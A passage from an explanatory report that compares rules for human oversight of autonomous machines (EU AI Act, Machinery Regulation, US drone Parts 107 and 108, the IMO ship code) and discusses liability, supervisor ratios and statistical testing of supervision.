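Article 26 of the AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Commission's instructions for the machinery rules cover the design requirements and several of the provider's duties, but not Article 26, so the transfer seems to leave this duty out. A manufacturer may have to build a robot that a competent person can oversee, while the obligation to employ such a person has to come from workplace-safety law.

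### Drones: one pilot, one aircraft

US rules have so far required much closer supervision. Under Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's regulations, a pilot or a network of visual observers must keep a commercial drone in sight throughout its flight unless the agency has granted a waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. A pilot also needs a waiver to fly more than one drone at a time. The remote pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it.

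Part 107 requires the pilot to make sure that the drone will not create an undue hazard if control fails for any reason. It does not specify what the drone must do when it loses contact. Flying home, landing and hovering could all meet the requirement, depending on what is below.

On 7 August 2025, US agencies proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. Each company would appoint an operations supervisor and flight coordinators. An agency description quoted in Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* gives the supervisor the last word on whether the company's drones are flown safely and securely. The supervisor would also be responsible for compliance and for ensuring that staff are adequately trained, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108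 NPRM* (2025). Drone U's *New FAA Regulations* describes the flight coordinator's role as tactical oversight.

Under the proposal, one supervisor could therefore be responsible for every aircraft a company operates without watching any of them.

The agency sent its final version for White House review on 10 July 2026, but the text was not yet public (Harrison 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The number of aircraft per coordinator and the procedure for lost contact depend on that text. Until a final rule takes effect, companies need a waiver to fly aircraft beyond the operator's sight.

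### Ships: a voluntary code on top of binding rules

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July and applies to cargo ships, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*. It is voluntary and goal-based, meaning it sets the level of safety a ship must reach but allows different ways of reaching it. The code does not cover an ocean glider like Redwing.

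The International Maritime Organization's (IMO) safety code for autonomous ships is not yet binding. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) gives the timetable for a mandatory version: a working group in December 2026 to plan a period of gathering experience, adoption by 1 July 2030, and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

Autonomous ships must obey the existing mandatory conventions. The international collision rules require every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, by sight and hearing as well as by all available means. This duty falls on the vessel, so a person in a control centre on shore might fulfil it with cameras and microphones. It is much less clear that software could do so alone.

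In 2022, an IMO working group provisionally agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who need not be on board but should have the means to intervene when necessary. The group did not intend a higher level of autonomy to remove the master's responsibility.

*A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, from the NUS Centre for International Law, analysed an advanced draft of the code because the final text was not public at the time. Drafts of the code required designers to prepare a "fallback state" for a ship that can no longer operate within its planned limits, for example because it has lost contact. Shipowners would need to check the adopted text to know whether one master may take charge of several ships.

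### Who answers for the outcome?

The next table compares the duties under the rules discussed above, leaving out the unpublished US rule.

| Rule | Watch continuously | Be able to stop the machine | Answer for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | No | Yes, remotely and with a view of the machine | Manufacturer, for the design |
| AI Act | No, but people must be able to monitor it | Yes | Provider for the design, user for assigning competent people |
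| US Part 107 | Yes, by sight | Pilot must be able to direct the drone | Remote pilot in command |
| Ship code and conventions | Yes, through a lookout | Yes, under the 2022 positions | A human master, under the 2022 positions |

The last column covers only the duties these rules assign. If a robot injures someone, national law usually determines who must pay, and more than one party may be liable. A manufacturer may be liable for a defective product, an employer for unsafe working arrangements, and a supervisor for carelessness. The EU's revised product liability rules, which treat software as a product, cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

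A supervisor's title is a poor guide to how much blame they deserve. It seems fair to hold supervisors responsible only for problems that they knew about or should have noticed, and had the time and means to prevent. If the trapped ANYmal had been blocking an escape route, it would have made no sense to blame the CERBERUS supervisor for failing to move it. Blame would be much more reasonable if a supervisor had ignored a clear alert for ten minutes.

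If liability depends only on who was on duty, a company can save on staff by giving one person too many machines, while that person bears the legal risk. Records of what the screen showed, how many requests were waiting and how long each had waited would help a court decide whether the supervisor or the staffing was at fault.

### Counting people or testing performance

Part 107's limit of one drone per pilot is a fixed staffing rule. An inspector can check it by counting, and a company cannot undercut a more careful competitor by reducing its staff. The limit also provides some protection when a storm stops a whole fleet at once, or while nobody knows how often a new machine fails.

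But the right ratio depends on the robot and where it operates. MARBLE's wheeled Huskies needed so much less manual driving than its Spots that a single ratio would have been too strict for the Huskies or too loose for the Spots. A fixed ratio also gives a company no reason to buy a robot that needs less help, and a company can meet it even if the supervisor is asleep.

Rules avoid these problems when they require a demonstrated level of performance. The proposed US rule moves in this direction. FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* describes it as replacing case-by-case approval with performance-based requirements and industry standards. Under such requirements, a company with better robots or better displays could employ fewer supervisors per machine.

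It is hard to prove that serious failures are rare. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that robots cause fewer than one serious accident per 10,000 hours. If accidents happen at random at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). That chance falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3, so a company needs about 30,000 hours without a serious accident. Twenty robots that each work 2,000 hours a year would take nine months to reach that total, and four robots would take almost four years. A major software update or a move to rougher ground could make much of that evidence out of date.

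Testing the supervision directly is much quicker. An inspector could stage faults and check whether someone responds within the time each robot can safely wait. If the supervisors respond in time to 59 faults in a row, the inspector can be 95% confident that they would respond in time at least 95% of the time, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. This works only if the staged faults resemble real ones, and it provides little information about the robots' own safety.

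A reasonable compromise is to start with a required minimum staff and let a company reduce it as it passes such tests and builds up accident-free hours. Some requirements should stay fixed, such as a named person on call and a safe response when nobody answers. The inspector should also choose when to test, because a company could otherwise schedule the test for a quiet afternoon with its best supervisor on duty, even if a tired supervisor handles twice as many robots at night.
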